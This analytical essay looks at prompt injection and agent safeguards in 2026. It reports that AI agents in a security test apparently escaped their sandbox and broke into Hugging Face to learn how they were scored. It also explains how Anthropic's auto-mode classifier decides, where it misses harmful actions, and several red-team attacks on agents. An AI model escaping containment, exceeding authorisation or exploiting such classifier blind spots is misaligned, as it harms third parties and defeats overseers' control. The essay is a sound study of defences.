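The year's most dramatic incident, which was of a different kind, happened in July while OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn security flaws into working attacks. Its agents escaped from their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in a program that gave them limited access to the internet. They spent five days breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and copying data from it. Willison wrote in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the aim was to steal the answers to the test. But the evaluation organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

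Either way, this was a failure of containment, not prompt injection. The sandbox should have held whatever the agents tried. They were pursuing a task that OpenAI had set them, but by means it had not authorised. Nobody had planted text for them to find, so a filter for injected instructions would have made no difference.

That is a little awkward for Rehberger and Willison, who trust sandboxes more than any other safeguard. But few sandboxes have to contain some of the world's most capable models working on cyberattacks without their usual guardrails.

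Similar break-ins soon came to light at Anthropic and Meta, whose models were supposed to be cut off from the internet during security tests but were not. Willison reports that Anthropic found its first three cases only after OpenAI's incident prompted it to check its logs. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the tests. The earliest case dated from April, and nobody noticed for about three months. This is quite close to what Vaughan meant by structural secrecy, though it has little to do with prompt injection.

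### What would fulfil the forecast

Willison never said exactly what would count as the disaster, though his earlier comments give most of a definition. In December 2025 he was waiting for a headline-grabbing injection attack that caused real economic harm, and in January he made the forecast specifically about coding agents. Pike (2025), in *What will be AI's Challenger disaster*, is stricter and requires an event "so publicly catastrophic" that people completely rethink safety, as NASA did when it grounded the shuttle for more than two years. Even the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber car in 2018, did not meet that condition.

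The prediction can therefore fairly be called fulfilled only if attackers hijack coding agents with planted text and do serious damage outside a laboratory, publicly enough to change how companies and programmers run their agents. The Hugging Face break-in drew attention, and *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reported that the state had sued the company over it. But the break-in involved no planted text, and Willison evidently did not count it, since he still hoped in August to be proved wrong.

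By this test, the forecast had not come true by early December 2026, with about a month left. If it fails, that will be a reason to doubt Willison's timing, particularly after his earlier misses, but a weaker reason to doubt Rehberger, whose argument does not depend on a date. The forecast might well have come true in February if the attacker behind the Cline release had stolen users' passwords instead of installing another agent.

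## What do AI companies answer, and do their tests settle the matter?

Anthropic gives the best answer to Rehberger. It starts from a problem he had pointed out himself, that people who see too many permission prompts stop reading them. If a second model catches more dangerous actions than those people do, users are safer letting the model do the checking. On this reasoning, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, except where a user or administrator had set a different default. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans.

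Anthropic also had a commercial reason to offer auto mode. At businesses that adopted it, the people who use it submit about 25% more code changes, and an agent that doesn't stop to ask for approval can work for hours. This doesn't make the safety evidence wrong, but the evidence needs close examination because Anthropic produced or paid for most of it.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic explained in March that auto mode checks both what Claude reads and what it does. When Claude opens a file or web page, a filter scans the text for apparent attempts to hijack the agent. If it finds one, it adds a warning before Claude sees the text.

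When Claude then proposes an action, simple rules decide the easy cases. Claude can search and read files, and it can edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second model, the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags.

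The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the documents Claude has read. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to some website. The classifier never sees the file, so the instruction can't influence it directly. It sees only a command to send out passwords, which the user never asked for. An injection therefore has to get past the filter and then make Claude propose something that looks like what the user wanted. After a block, Claude usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

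In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not clearly permit Claude to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

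Before changing the default, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the classifier missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%.

### People against the classifier

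In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

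Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked six that auto mode had allowed. In this study, keeping the human prompt as a second check would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake did them no harm, and a programmer whose own files are at stake may read more carefully. But even at three times the testers' detection rate, real users would catch only about 41%.

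A comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own mode, and the flagged sessions are not a random sample. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage will be lower even if the mode prevents no harmful actions.

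Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also said he worries more about prompt injection than about an agent's accidents. The study provides little evidence about injection, because its commands were obviously dangerous and an attacker would try to make a command look harmless.

### None out of 720

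Anthropic commissioned a separate test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each with planted text that could lead to harm such as data theft or fraud, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in its coding agent Codex with a similar automatic reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded, although OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

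Anthropic's wording is slightly unclear about whether the 720 attempts were for each model or for all three together. The percentages imply 720 for each, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 19.03% of attempts without the reviewer, which is 137 out of 720. The three Claude models would then have faced 2,160 attempts in all.

The Claude models also did very well in bypass mode, with no extra safeguards. The attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which works out at two in 2,160. So the models' own resistance stopped nearly all the attacks in this test, and the drop from two successes to none with the safeguards on could easily be luck.

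Anthropic has better evidence for auto mode itself in the safety report it published with Opus 5. In 129 simulated browser environments, with ten attempts at each, attacks on the unprotected model succeeded 3.7% of the time, and none succeeded with auto mode on. For the less resistant Mythos 5, auto mode reduced the rate from 29.7% to zero. The Decoder titled its article on the result *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the article explains that the zero rate depends on auto mode.

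### Six thousand emails

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval connected an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to an email address and publicly invited people to make it reveal a secret file. Its main protection was about fifteen lines of instructions, which told it never to reveal the file or run commands in response to an email. After three days, 1,600 senders had written 4,000 emails and the secret had not leaked, according to Irarrázaval's *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026).

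By the time Willison (2026) wrote about the challenge in June, about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, and none had yet succeeded. He was surprised, and conceded that the companies' training does seem to have made these attacks much harder. He still would not use an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

The conditions favoured the agent in some ways. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the messages looked like a coordinated security exercise. It later began skipping emails as obvious attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Most attempts were single emails, and he thought an attacker who could exchange twenty messages with the agent would be more dangerous. But Opus 4.6 is older than the models in Anthropic's August test, and newer models may well do better.

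### What a clean record can prove

Suppose *n* independent attempts each have the same chance *p* of succeeding. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. If *p* were higher than that, the chance of at least one success would be more than 95%.

For 720 failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.42% per attempt, and for 6,000 it is 0.05%. The true rates could be far lower. But even a 0.05% rate would not protect anyone from a persistent attacker. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and sending 10,000 emails costs very little.

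The attempts were probably not independent, either. Running the same scenario ten times against the same model is closer to one trial than to ten. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper bound rises to about 4%. One participant in the email challenge sent 20 variations in four minutes, so it may be fairer to count the 2,000 people than the 6,000 emails, which gives an upper bound of 0.15%.

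Anthropic's results for Opus 5 include a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks that had the model control a computer through its screen. With the model reasoning before it acted and the injection filter on, 0.25% of attempts succeeded, or about seven in 2,800, all on the same task. An attacker who had found that weak spot would have succeeded about once in every 29 attempts, compared with once in 400 across all the tasks.

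Such a bound applies only to attacks similar to those tested, so it doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new method. Trajectory Labs used attacks that had been refined against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode. Anthropic itself warns that fixed collections of attacks can give "a false sense of security".

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, the academic researchers Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not supposed to send anything without the user's permission. Their original emails got it to send something without permission in under 1% of cases. They then had another model rewrite the emails in response to the assistant's behaviour, with up to 15 rounds in each of three separate runs, and the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. A test that used only the original emails would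 have made this assistant look almost perfectly safe. However, the attacking model could read the assistant's standing instructions, which a real attacker usually can't, and the assistant had neither auto mode nor a newer model's training.

In August, Rehberger reported that his attack on auto mode had succeeded in most of a small number of trials, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page*. Anthropic told him that auto mode was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, that it is "a convenience feature" that relies on a "best-effort" classifier. Willison (2026) later added a correction after a reader pointed out that the attack was not a classic prompt injection. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 720 failures, but it shows that attackers can use kinds of attack that a company hasn't tested.

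### Fixed limits

Rehberger and Willison still prefer sandboxes to relying on a model's judgement. After the August result, both recommended running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network connections and no access to passwords.

Anthropic agrees that sandboxes are safe but considers them hard work. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. This is a fair point, because people who turn off a sandbox to get their work done lose its protection.

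OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, imposes fixed limits. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for large organisations, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. When the setting is on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so it makes no live request that could carry a secret to an attacker. The setting also turns off several features, including agent mode.

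Lockdown Mode restricts one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, the ways data can leave the system. Willison (2026) liked it because no AI system decides whether the data may leave. He also concluded that if some users need this mode, ChatGPT's normal settings do not reliably protect everyone else against a determined attacker. OpenAI says most people don't need it.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* states that even with the mode on, planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answers, and data may still escape through connected apps or undiscovered techniques. The mode also has no effect on network access in Codex, so it doesn't protect the coding agents that worry Willison most.

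Fixed rules can also have gaps. In July, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer through a gap in a rule that limited which web addresses Claude could open. Anthropic closed the gap by removing the permission that had allowed it. The main advantage of a fixed rule is that once someone finds a gap, engineers can close it and check that it stays closed. They can retrain a classifier on a new attack and measure its failure rate again, but a similar attack may still work.

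### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

Officials and companies have been fairly frank about this. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025, four days after Rehberger's essay. He wrote that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way attacks on databases can be. He advised organisations to concentrate on fixed safeguards and to beware of any product that claims to "stop" the problem. A language model may be the wrong tool, he added, if the remaining risk is too high for the system. He thanked Rehberger for discussing the subject with him, so the two warnings are not entirely independent.

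Later that month, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. OpenAI had trained a model to find new attacks on its Atlas browser so that the company could defend against them before outsiders found them. In one demonstration, a user asked the browser's agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email got it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

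Anthropic similarly wrote about Claude Opus 4.5 that "no browser agent is immune". By August 2026 some of its staff sounded more confident. Willison quotes one of them, Thariq Shihipar, as joking that Anthropic should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". In the announcement itself, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a theoretical reason to think some of the risk will remain. They argue that prompt injection often relies on claims that could be true, rather than on instructions hidden in data. For example, an assistant might get an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the assistant can't check the approval, an honest email and a forged one can look exactly the same, so the assistant has to treat them the same way. If it grants the refund with probability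 *p*, it pays the fraudster with probability *p* and turns away the honest traveller with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 100%, however well the model is trained.

The argument is sound, but it applies only when the agent can't tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show such cases will always exist. Checking a digital signature or asking the user would resolve many of them. Some attacks also involve actions that hardly anyone would want, such as sending their passwords to a stranger, and a system can refuse these every time with little loss of usefulness.

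Auto mode avoids part of the problem because the classifier ignores claims in emails and files. This keeps forged approvals from having any effect, but it also means that a colleague's genuine approval doesn't count unless the user repeats it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe this trade-off, and Anthropic has mostly chosen the safer side.

### Is the new default normalization?

Rehberger feared that companies would relax human oversight because nothing had gone wrong, but Anthropic did so because it had measured the oversight and found it poor. It also paid outsiders to attack the replacement, fixed some of the weaknesses they found and published failure rates. Barkett and colleagues would expect a learning organisation to change its rules in response to safety findings, and on its face Anthropic did this.

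Measurement alone doesn't rule out normalization, though, since NASA's engineers also measured the erosion of the O-rings. The standard of comparison matters too. Anthropic set out to show that auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That is a low standard, partly because Claude Code asked for approval so often that users became less careful. A sandbox or a careful reviewer would be a much higher standard, and Anthropic still recommends a careful reviewer for important changes to live systems.

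Even so, the new default hardly seems like normalization of deviance, because most people were barely reading the prompts and the classifier blocks much of what they would have let through. The danger is that users will take the good results as a reason to give agents more access or run them without a sandbox.

Anthropic's reply to Rehberger is more like what happened at NASA. Rehberger showed that a safeguard could fail, and Anthropic classed the failure as within the design. The company can fairly say that it never promised more than a best effort, but a customer who has read that none of 720 attacks succeeded may expect more.
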